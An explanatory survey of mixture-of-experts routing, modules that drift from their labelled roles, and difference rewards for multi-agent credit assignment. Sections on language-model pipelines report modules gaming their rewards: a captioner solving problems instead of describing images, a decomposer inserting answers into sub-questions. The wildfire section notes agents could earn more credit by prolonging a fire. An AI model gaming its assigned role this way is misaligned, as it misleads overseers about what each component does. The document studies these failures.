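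The fractions fᵢ come from discrete selections and have no useful derivative, so the gradient passes through the probabilities, lowering the scores of heavily used experts and raising those of little-used ones. Because every probability depends on every score, each token now affects the router vectors of all the experts, including those that never processed it.

A newer method leaves the gradients alone. It adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score and adjusts it after every batch:

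bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(1/N − fᵢ)

The bias increases by a small step u for an expert that receives less than its share of selections, and decreases by u for an overloaded expert. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weights in the sum still come from the original scores.

Either method can equalise the traffic, but this does not make all experts equally good. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, argue that an expert which is rarely the best choice remains poorly trained, and that the model performs worse when the router picks it anyway. Their method gives extra weight to the loss on tokens handled by experts with high losses. When they forced the router to use middle-ranked experts, the increase in loss was 4.3% smaller with their method than with ordinary training.

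The amount of data over which a model balances its experts also matters. A small batch may contain only a few documents on a few subjects, so if each batch has to use all the experts evenly, the router must spread a single subject over many of them. This could explain why models that balance over small batches use the same experts for every topic, an earlier finding that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) discuss in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*.

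### How the router and its experts learn together

Ahrac and colleagues point out that a router vector and its expert learn from the same tokens in a very similar way. For a token with hidden state x, the router computes rᵢ · x, and each neuron in the expert's first layer starts by computing w · x, where w is the neuron's weight vector. The gradient of each product with respect to its weights is x, so the loss gradients on rᵢ and w are both multiples of x, with different multipliers. Under plain gradient descent, both vectors therefore accumulate multiples of the hidden states of the tokens that the router sent to that expert.

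The two numbers can differ in size and sign, so this alone does not guarantee that the router prefers the tokens to which the expert responds most strongly. Ahrac and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through three open models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that in all three, selected experts with higher router scores had stronger internal responses. They also removed the router's direction from the inputs of the selected experts while keeping the selection and weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. The experts therefore use some of the same information as the router.

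The balancing loss interferes with this shared history because it adds hidden states from the whole stream of text to every router vector. Ahrac and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens. The router in each layer chose six of 64 experts per token, and two more experts were always active. One model used the balancing loss, and the other used only the biases. They then measured the average cosine similarity between the router vectors in a layer, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

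| Layer | With the balancing loss | With biases only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The vectors were nearly three times as similar with the balancing loss as without it. However, only the model with the balancing loss also had a *z-loss*. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, stresses that the z-loss limits the size of the scores and does not balance the load. Part of the difference might come from the z-loss.

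Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the balancing loss erodes specialization, but router vectors can be similar without routing badly. A component that all the vectors share adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the selection of experts nor the softmax output. Wang and colleagues treat each hidden state as a shared part plus an individual part. They prove, for a simplified version of the balancing loss, that near the minimum of the loss the shared part contributes equally to every expert's score. This could happen because all the router vectors have the same component along the shared direction, or because none of them has any. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, they found that the router's scores in the later layers depended little on the shared direction.

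The effect on prediction was also small. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.09 with the balancing loss and 15.01 with the biases. Teng and colleagues found the opposite ranking in larger models. At 10.3 billion parameters, the average score on seven benchmarks was 0.6625 with the balancing loss and 0.6431 with the biases, and the loss also did better in a smaller pair of models. They tuned the step size of the biases separately for the larger model, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the balancing loss does serious damage.

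If router vectors mostly summarise the tokens they have received, a running average should be able to replace them. Ahrac and colleagues built a *centroid router*, which has no trainable weights. Each expert keeps a moving average of the hidden states it receives, and the router sends each new token to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to the token's hidden state, with biases to balance the load across experts.

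| Method | Training perplexity | Excess load on the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 15.09 | 53% |
| Biases only | 15.01 | 8% |
| Centroid router | 15.40 | 4% |

The centroid router balanced the load best, and its perplexity was only 2.6% higher than the learned router with biases. The gap was largest on rare tokens and on tokens that lie between experts, where averages work poorly for routing, and the two routers performed equally well on the most frequent tokens. The result comes from a single design at one modest size, but it suggests that much of what a router learns is to group similar hidden states.

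### What experts specialize in

Despite their name, experts do not always specialize in a subject such as biology or law. They do specialize when the data contain clear groups. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) cites early work in which experts specialized in well-defined clusters of artificial data, but adds that specialization is hard to measure on real text. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that some early multilingual models had experts that mainly served particular languages, but in general-purpose models it describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays active across all subjects.

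Wang and colleagues argue that expert specialization should be explained by how the network arranges its hidden states rather than by subject area. In their account, the router only divides up that arrangement. Its scores are products of its vectors and the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, whatever they are about. Very different hidden states may also get similar scores. The researchers confirmed both patterns in five models.

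The resulting patterns are often hard for people to interpret. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than when they answered entirely different questions. In the deeper layers, texts on unrelated subjects sometimes activated almost identical sets of experts. Context also affects which experts a word activates. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about code activated largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

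Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by looking for smaller tasks. Across 12 models, they tested how well single neurons in mixtures and in ordinary networks could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. Neurons inside experts did better, and the advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts. The method somewhat favours mixtures, because it picks the best expert in the model for each concept, which gives a mixture many more candidates. It also tests an expert only on tokens that the router has already sent to it.

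Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label hundreds of experts based on text where each expert was highly active, and had another model check the labels on new examples. They describe the experts as specialists in narrow tasks. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific texts. That task is more specific than "mathematics" but isn't tied to a single token.

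A label like this may still capture only part of what an expert does. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that people can often interpret. In every layer, more than half of about a million features had a single dominant expert. This is strong evidence that experts differ, but in a layer with 128 experts, each would be dominant for more than 4,000 features on average.

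In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) asked whether the features of one expert belong together. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each one by meaning to one of about 50 groups. If each expert had a single subject, its features should fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in one deep layer of each. These averages are closer to what a random collection would give than to what a subject would give, even though a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several groups.

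Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features share an expert because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. They also attribute this sharing to load balancing over small batches, as described above. The load-balancing explanation is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and must span many subjects, unless its training balances load over smaller parts of each batch. A language model predicted routing in gpt-oss-20b with a score of 0.49 when they described each expert by its collection of features, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on individual tokens.

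These findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' geometric argument. If the hidden states at closing brackets resemble each other, a router that groups similar states will send them to the same expert, which then learns to handle them. That expert can also receive several other groups of tokens unrelated to brackets. Experts do acquire distinct roles, but most of these roles seem to be sets of small tasks, so naming a single subject or task describes them poorly.

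An expert's apparent role can also depend on when researchers observe it. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with different meanings may activate nearly the same experts while the model reads them, but different ones once it starts to write. Many studies of specialization use benchmark questions of fewer than 200 tokens, so the roles they identify may not hold for answers thousands of tokens long.

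## Modules that do not do what their label says

Nobody assigns an expert a specific task, so an expert that handles an odd mix of tasks has not failed. In other modular systems, each module has a name and a task, such as finding the dogs in a photograph, and people read the modules' outputs as an account of how the system reached its answer. That account is correct only if the modules do what their names describe, which training on the final answer does not guarantee.

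### Many divisions of labour with the same loss

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, analyse systems in which a neural network f turns an input x into concepts, such as the digits in an image, and a fixed rule β turns the concepts into an answer. If f* is the network the designers had in mind, they prove that f reaches the best possible loss exactly when

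β(f(x)) = β(f*(x))

for practically every input that can occur in training. This condition constrains only the answers. If the rule gives the same answer for two different sets of concepts, a sufficiently flexible network can report one in place of the other without any increase in the loss.

Suppose the network reads handwritten digits one at a time and the rule adds them. The training set has two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. More data would help here, because an example with two 4s and the sum 8 would rule this solution out.

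Sometimes no amount of data will make a module do what its label says. If a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops the car whenever it should. The mistake matters only when the rule changes. If the same network were used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it would let the ambulance drive on with pedestrians in the road.

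Marconato and colleagues also count the wrong solutions. Suppose the input shows two bits and the correct answer is whether they differ. The inputs 00 and 11 share one answer, and 01 and 10 share the other. A network that sees both bits at once can report either of two pairs for each of the four inputs and still lead to the correct answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 solutions with perfect answers, and 15 of them report the wrong bits for at least one input. If the same network has to read each bit separately, the only wrong solution left is to flip every bit.

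The theorem shows that wrong solutions exist, not that training will find them. It also assumes that the second part is a fixed rule. When that part learns too, even more solutions fit, as in the earlier example, where any two multipliers with a product of 1 gave zero loss.

### Measuring what modules do

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how far trained modules depart from their intended roles. Earlier studies had mostly inspected a few examples by eye. They used *neural module networks*, which translate a sentence into a small program and run it with trained modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers. The part that counts the black dogs is

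`count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`

A separate network first proposes 36 boxes around objects in the image. The `find` module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, `filter` should keep the probability high only for black dogs, and `count` turns the probabilities into a number. The error in the final answer passes back through `count` to `filter` and then to `find`.

They tested such networks on NLVR2, a task of judging whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text. In the text version, modules select words instead of boxes. The image networks were given correct programs, so their failures could not be due to errors in translating the sentence into a program.

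Subramanian and colleagues measured *module-wise faithfulness*, meaning how well each module does what its label says. For 536 image examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The modules were scored by F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of correct boxes that were selected. A perfect F1 is 1, but the proposed boxes limited the score to 0.89. For 215 text questions, annotators marked the correct words, and the score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the module gave those words, so lower is better.

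The most flexible image network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, nearly as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7%). The modular network's faithfulness score was only 0.11. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet `count` returned the correct number, three.

### How work moves to another module

That network's counting module was powerful enough to do the other modules' work. If pᵢ is the probability for box i and vᵢ is a vector of visual features of the box, it computes

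count = h(Σ pᵢvᵢ)

where h is a small neural network. The slope of the count with respect to pᵢ is ∇h · vᵢ, so it depends on what h has learned. If h happens to respond negatively to a dog's features, lowering that dog's probability raises the count. Training then fits `find` to h, whether or not the result picks out dogs.

The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities, so its output always rises by the same amount as any one of them. It has no weights, so it can't learn another module's task. However, it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. Graph-count is a compromise with fewer than 300 weights. It learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones, but it does not receive the visual features as input.

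| Counting module | Sees visual features | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count (flexible) | Yes | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count (simple sum) | No | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count (compromise) | No | 69.6% | 0.28 |

A module that is too weak can also lose part of its function to later layers. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes artificial tasks for networks in which general-purpose layers follow a set of separate modules. When the modules had fewer than two layers, the later layers often computed part of the modules' functions, and adding more later layers made this more common. When the modules had two or more layers, the number of later layers had no effect on this. Strengthening the modules may therefore be an alternative to weakening the later layers.

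Subramanian and colleagues' text network could use a bypass, a module called `extract-answer` that reads the answer straight from the passage. When a program consists of this module alone, the other modules get no training from that question, just as experts that a router does not select get no training from that input. Removing the bypass improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Some of that loss was to be expected, because the bypass also handled questions that the other modules could not express.

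If designers leave out a module, another module may learn to do its job. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the program `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` first selects all the touchdowns and then the longest. Without the sorting module `find-max-num`, `find` has to select the longest touchdown by itself. In one example, the `find` module of a network trained without sorting modules missed a two-yard touchdown that it should have included.

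The average scores support this mechanism less clearly. The network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a deterioration. That score is worse than the 6.5 of a full network trained with extra supervision, but better than the 11.2 of a full network trained without it. The scores therefore support their reading only if the reduced network also had the extra supervision.

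A module can also take over another module's work because it receives too much information. In `filter[red](find[car])`, `find` should select all cars. But language models represent each word in its context, so the vector for "car" may also contain "red". `find` can then select only the red cars, which leaves nothing for `filter` to remove.

### The price of faithful modules

Subramanian and colleagues tried to restrict this information by blanking out the words that did not belong to a module's own step. With Graph-count, this raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33, but accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%. They also supervised the intermediate outputs by first training `find` and `filter` on another collection of images with labelled boxes. This raised faithfulness to 0.36 and left accuracy unchanged. Combining the two methods raised faithfulness to 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7%, 2.5 points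 below the flexible network.

The improvement is smaller when scores are averaged over individual uses of a module (0.39 to 0.55) than when they are averaged over examples (0.11 to 0.47). A low score does not always mean that a module has the wrong role. `find` scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, so it may have been bad at recognising rare objects.

In the text network, automatically generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates improved the overall faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The general `find` module's faithfulness score also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although it received no labels. Supervising a few modules can therefore help the others, probably because it leaves fewer ways to divide the task among them. In simple cases, a little supervision may be enough. If the only label is a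 sum of 10, nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 fit equally well, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes resolving the ambiguity with one labelled image per digit.

Simpler modules and supervision have drawbacks besides lower accuracy. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of systems that answer questions about images, points out that simpler modules are harder to extend to new tasks and that supervision requires more annotation.

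Faithful modules, which do what their labels say, should work better in new combinations, but the evidence is mixed. On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues tested longer programs and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On DROP, they trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums. Extra supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, though it may have helped directly, not only by making the modules more faithful. Berlot-Attwell describes another module network that failed on new combinations even when given correct programs, which suggests that its modules worked only in the combinations they were trained in.

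Even a module with accurate outputs can pass on more than its label suggests. Concept-based models predict named properties of an input and then use them to predict the answer. Suppose one gives "has wings" a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both are correct, but the next module can use the difference to identify the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that these models often encode extra information in this way because it improves the final answer. To detect it, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the predicted concepts and the true ones predict the answer. If the predicted concepts do better, they contain extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that accuracy may fall substantially if this information is removed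 and the final module has to rely on the named concepts alone.

### The same problem in language-model pipelines

Similar shifts also occur in recent systems, which pass text between modules and train them with rewards. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) trained two pipelines only on whether the final answer was correct. In both, accuracy rose while the modules departed further from their roles. One pipeline had a decomposer, meant to split a question into simpler ones. After the fourth pass through the data, the share of its sub-questions that already contained the answer tripled within one pass. In the other pipeline, which answers from retrieved documents, the modules departed from their roles gradually.

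Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, trained a captioner to describe images for a separate reasoning model that could not see them. The captioner earned a reward when the reasoner answered correctly, and it began to solve the problems instead of describing the images. They then subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever a correct answer followed from a text with no caption. For about the first 150 steps, over 95% of the texts contained captions, and average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 53.2%. The penalty applies only when the caption is missing, so the captioner could still add a solution to its caption.

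The reasoner also affected what the captioner learned. With a weak reasoner, the captioner wrote overlong captions that included inaccurate solutions, and with a strong one it wrote short captions, which Gou and colleagues suspect left out details. A reasoner of medium strength gave the best final accuracy.

*Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a bypass in a similar system, in which one set of weights acts as both an Observer that writes captions and a Solver that answers. If the Solver saw the image too early in training, it ignored the caption. Different captions then received nearly the same reward, so GRPO gave the Observer little to learn from. Hiding the image from the Solver for the first 40 of 200 steps raised the larger model's average accuracy from 47.2% to 49.6%. Miao and colleagues also gave the Observer no reward if a separate model judged that its caption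 revealed the answer.

A module's text may not show whether the module has taken over another's job. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines in which one language model rewrites retrieved documents for a smaller reader model. The models were prompted and had no joint training. Deleting the correct answer from the rewritten text lowered the reader's score by 28 to 64 points more than deleting a random phrase of the same length. Li and colleagues conclude that better-organised evidence accounts for less than half of the rewriter's benefit. But a faithful summary of the evidence would usually contain the answer too, and deleting it would lower any reader's score. The test shows that the reader depends on the answer being present, but not whether the rewriter worked out the answer or kept it from the documents.

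Like Subramanian and colleagues' work, the experiments with trained pipelines show that a good final score does not ensure that modules perform their assigned roles. Correcting the modules raised accuracy in both image-captioning systems, whereas the remedy in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* lowered it, by very different amounts in the two pipelines. The effect on accuracy may depend on how useful the shortcut was. A captioner that solves problems itself makes poor use of a better reasoner, so correcting it helps. A reader that answers from memory is often right, so making it rely on the documents loses some correct answers, although it is then more likely to give up-to-date answers when the documents change.

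## Shared, local and difference rewards

Several of the pipelines above trained their modules on whether the final answer was correct. If every agent receives that same result as its reward, it is a *shared reward*. A *local reward* depends on one agent's own output or on its share of the result. According to *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with local rewards may work against the common goal, while a shared reward makes credit assignment hard. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) proposed two tests that make this trade-off precise, and a *difference reward* that does well on both.

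### Factored and learnable rewards

Let aᵢ be the action of agent i and a₋ᵢ the actions of all the others. G is the system reward and gᵢ is the reward that agent i receives. The rewards are *factored* if, for every agent and any two of its actions aᵢ and aᵢ′,

gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ gᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) exactly when G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

In other words, if the other agents keep their actions fixed, any change that raises an agent's own reward also raises the system reward, though it may lower other agents' rewards. When no agent can gain by changing its action alone, no change by a single agent can improve the system reward either. The system may still be stuck at a mediocre result if an improvement requires two agents to change at once.

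A shared reward is always factored, because gᵢ and G are the same number. Its weakness is *learnability*, which compares how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own action and to everyone else's:

λᵢ = ‖∂gᵢ/∂aᵢ‖ / ‖∂gᵢ/∂a₋ᵢ‖

The actions here are vectors, so that the derivatives are defined. The numerator is the signal the agent can learn from, and the denominator is the noise from its teammates. The value of λᵢ depends on the units of the actions, so it is useful only for comparing two possible rewards for the same agent.

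In general, no reward can be perfect on both tests. Suppose two agents each choose a number and the system reward is the product a₁·a₂. A perfectly learnable reward for the first agent would depend on a₁ alone. But raising a₁ helps the system when a₂ is positive and harms it when a₂ is negative, so no such reward can be factored.

### Why subtraction helps

The difference reward is the system reward minus what it would have been without the agent's action:

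Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ)

Here c is a fixed default, usually no action. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

The subtracted term does not contain aᵢ. If the agent switches from aᵢ′ to aᵢ while the others stay put, this term cancels:

Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

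The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the system's, so the difference reward is factored. For the same reason, the numerator of λᵢ is the same as under the shared reward. The denominator becomes

‖∂G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/∂a₋ᵢ − ∂G(c, a₋ᵢ)/∂a₋ᵢ‖

The two derivatives cancel wherever the other agents would have had the same effect without agent i. Suppose the system reward is the number of boxes a team loads. On Monday agent i loads 3 and the others load 50, and on Tuesday it loads 4 and the others load 42. The shared reward falls from 53 to 46 even though agent i loaded more boxes, while its difference reward rises from 3 to 4.

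Subtraction removes less noise when the agents depend on one another. If the system reward is a₁·a₂ and the default is zero, the subtracted term is also zero, and the difference reward equals the shared reward. The same happens in a pipeline that can answer only if both its searcher and writer succeed, because removing either gives a score of zero.

The subtracted term acts as a baseline. It may depend on the other agents' actions, but subtracting it does not change the expected policy gradient if the agents act once and draw their actions independently.

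When agents act over several steps, the proof also requires that the subtracted term not depend on any later effects of an agent's action, including changes in what the other agents do. Wolpert and Tumer call everything the action influences its *effect set*, and they hold all of it at default values in the subtracted term. Designers usually have to guess this set. A rough guess worked well in simulated network routing, where routers with difference rewards achieved higher total throughput than routers that always knew the shortest path. In other experiments, results were poor when the guess was bad.

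### The bar problem

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared the three kinds of reward on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle from economics about when to visit a popular bar. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights. A night with x visitors is worth

v(x) = x · e^(−x/6)

to the system, and G is the sum over all seven nights. The value of a night peaks at 2.21 with six visitors. With 24 visitors, it is only 0.44. There are four times as many agents as the 42 that would fill every night ideally, and nobody can stay at home.

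Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for each night and adjusts the estimate for the night it attended towards the reward it received. It usually picks nights with high estimates but sometimes tries others, and it experiments less as time goes on. Only the reward differed between the three versions:

| Reward | What an agent on a night with x visitors receives | System reward in week 2000 |
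|---|---|---|
| Equal division (local) | v(x)/x | 3.25 |
| Shared | The sum of v over all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Difference | v(x) − v(x − 1) | 13.05 |

When all nights counted equally, the difference reward typically led six agents to attend on each of six nights and the other 132 to crowd into the seventh. This is the best possible arrangement, because it sacrifices one night completely but gives the other six their maximum value. Under equal division, the agents typically spread almost evenly over the week, so every night was overcrowded.

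The shared reward also led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a variant where only one night had any value, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. Equal division never reached the best arrangement, and its results worsened as the agents learned.

### Why rewards that add up can fail

Under equal division, the agents' rewards always add up to the system reward, so any change that benefits every agent also benefits the system. But each agent learns from its own reward, and it will adopt a change that raises that reward even when the change reduces the others' rewards by more and so lowers the system reward.

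Suppose the agents have reached the best arrangement, and one of the 132 on the crowded night considers joining six others on a good night.

| Reward | If the agent stays | If it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.000 | 0.311 |
| Shared | 13.244 | 13.216 |
| Difference | 0.000 | −0.027 |

The move lowers the system reward by 0.027 because seven visitors are slightly too many. The newcomer gains 0.311 under equal division, while the six others lose 0.056 each, or 0.339 in total. More agents will follow until there are about 24 on every night. Each agent then receives only 0.018, but none can do better by moving alone. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to rush-hour traffic, where drivers who each minimise their own travel time produce a traffic jam, even if the city's goal is the sum of the drivers' goals.

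The move lowers the shared reward by only 0.2%, and the experiments of the 167 other agents easily hide such a small change. The difference reward contains the same penalty without most of that noise. Wolpert and Tumer put its learnability at about 11 times that of the shared reward when the agents are evenly spread, although their formula gives about 23 times for 168 agents. The difference reward also requires less communication, since an agent only needs to know the attendance on its own night.

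Difference rewards need not add up to any particular total, because a training signal, unlike a company's payments to its members out of its earnings, does not have to come out of a budget. In the best arrangement of the bar problem, they total 1.23, while the system reward is 13.24. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) calls this kind of payment the marginal contribution and contrasts it with the Shapley value, the only rule in its framework whose payments always add up to the system reward. In the bar problem, the Shapley value divides each night's reward equally among that night's visitors, because they are interchangeable.

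### How the roles emerge

The shape of v divides the agents between the crowded night and the good ones, even though they start out identical and the difference reward does not assign any of them to the crowded night. With 24 agents on every night, each one lowers the value of its night by 0.058. If an agent moved to another night, it would lower that night's value by only 0.052, because an extra visitor reduces the value less when the bar is already too full. The difference reward therefore draws agents towards the fullest night. As that night grows, the others empty until they have six visitors each. Each of the 36 agents on the good nights then earns 0.034 and would not gain by leaving.

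Chance decides which agents end up on the good nights. The other 132 have learned to avoid those nights. They contribute and earn almost nothing, but unlike free-riders under a shared reward, none of them could raise G by changing its own behaviour alone. G measures how good the nights are, not how many agents enjoy one. If designers object to most of the agents spending every week in an overcrowded bar, they need a different system reward.

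The choice of default action also matters. *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Wolpert and Tumer, tested three defaults on bar problems with 60 agents that each attended between one and six nights a week. Replacing the agent's action with an average one worked well in every version. Removing the action worked slightly less well when agents attended many nights, and pretending the agent attended every night worked badly when agents attended only a few. All these rewards are factored, so they differ only in how much noise they remove. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the version that subtracts the average action the "aristocrat utility" and notes that it is harder to compute. In the bar problem, it requires the attendance on all seven nights.

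A shared reward may be good enough for a small team. In the variant with one valuable night, Wolpert and colleagues found that it worked well with few agents but got worse as they added more, while performance under the difference reward hardly changed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents with one shared advantage and no estimate of each agent's contribution. The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The agents also changed how they divided work. The share of opening plans for building software that gave each agent a different part of the program to write fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate agents for building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. All the agents used the same weights and training used large batches, which may have helped to average out the noise. Teams can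 therefore improve without individual credit, though it might have made these teams better.

### A test on simulated wildfires

Even a small team can have a noisy reward if the outcome depends heavily on luck. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces FLARE, a simulator in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads randomly over a 64 by 64 grid. At each of up to 100 steps, each of these eight agents chooses where to move and whether to apply water or remove fuel. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better.

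The simulator can return to any moment and replay it. To compute an agent's difference reward, it runs the same step twice, with and without the agent's water or fuel removal, and measures how much burning the agent prevented. Both runs use the same random numbers. In a separate check under an earlier version of the rules, using different random numbers for the two runs made the variance of this measurement 934 times larger. Almost half of the measurements were then negative, implying that fighting the fire had made it worse, which is impossible under the simulator's rules.

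Moghaddasi compared this reward with a shared reward, the negative of the burning added in each step, and with a local reward that counted the cells an agent treated in or next to the fire. For each reward, Moghaddasi trained eight teams with different random seeds, using the same multi-agent policy-gradient method, MAPPO. Each trained team faced the same 30 new fires.

| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
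| Shared | 26.6% |
| Local | 24.7% |
| Difference | 20.9% |

These scores are averages of the middle four runs. The difference reward beat each of the others with all eight seeds, but its lead over the shared reward ranged from 0.8 to 9.5 points depending on the seed.

The local reward also beat the shared reward in all eight pairs, the opposite of the result in the bar problem. It isn't factored, because it rewards two agents for treating the same cell and rewards work that prevents no burning. But treating cells near a fire usually helps, and an agent can easily learn to earn the reward. A clear signal that is roughly right can therefore be better than an exactly right but very noisy one. In the bar problem, the local reward favoured the wrong actions in the situations that mattered.

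The difference reward also kept its advantage when the rules changed. By default, ground crews have unlimited water, and a fireline (a strip cleared of fuel) must start from the edge of the map or from another fireline. When Moghaddasi limited the water and also let firelines start from burned ground, the burn scores were 21.2% with the shared reward, 17.5% with the local one and 11.3% with the difference reward.

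The main limitation is that the replay covers only one step. A fireline may stop a fire ten steps later, but its builder gets no credit for that, because the line is already there in both versions of the later step. This favours work with an immediate effect. On one fire that Moghaddasi selected in advance, the ground crews with the difference reward mostly put water directly on the fire. Unlimited water made this easier, but it does not explain the difference reward's whole advantage over the shared reward, which was still 5.2 points when water was limited.

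The one-step reward is not exactly factored over a whole fire either. A crew that puts the fire out at once earns credit for a single step, while a crew that holds it back can earn credit at every step, so in principle agents could earn more by keeping a fire alive. The lower burn scores suggest this was not a serious problem here, but it could become one with better planners. Replaying more steps would help with both problems. Designers could also add a bonus for reaching a more promising state, such as one with a fireline in the fire's path. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that bonuses based on a rating of each state can speed up learning with difference rewards without changing the equilibria.

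The experiment also tested only one learning algorithm, in one simulated environment. Under the earlier rules, a simple scripted strategy did better than the difference-reward teams in two of five scenarios, one with several fires and one with more aircraft. The script had the advantage of knowing the positions of all the agents and the exact state of the fire. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, and an extra simulation for every agent. Without such a simulator, designers have to estimate each agent's contribution from samples or with a learned model.

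## Estimating what each agent contributed

The wildfire simulator could replay a step without one agent's action, but a team of language-model agents usually gets a single grade for its final answer. The designers then have to work out how much credit each agent deserves. In one common arrangement, several agents answer the same question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. The *winner-take-all* rule gives that reward only to the agent that wrote the answer. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that this rule can train agents towards the wrong goal.

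### Paying for selection

Take one question and two answers. The router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the two answers are worth R₁ and R₂. Without agent 1, the router would always use agent 2's answer. Agent 1's contribution, a difference reward averaged over the router's choice, is therefore

0.8·R₁ + 0.2·R₂ − R₂ = 0.8·(R₁ − R₂)

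| Who is right | Shared reward (average) | Winner-take-all pay for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward agent 1 takes from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Under winner-take-all, agent 1's reward is always the sum of the last two columns, which show what it contributed and what it took from agent 2. Agent 1 still receives 0.8 when both answers are right, even though it adds nothing. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 does harm but is not penalised.

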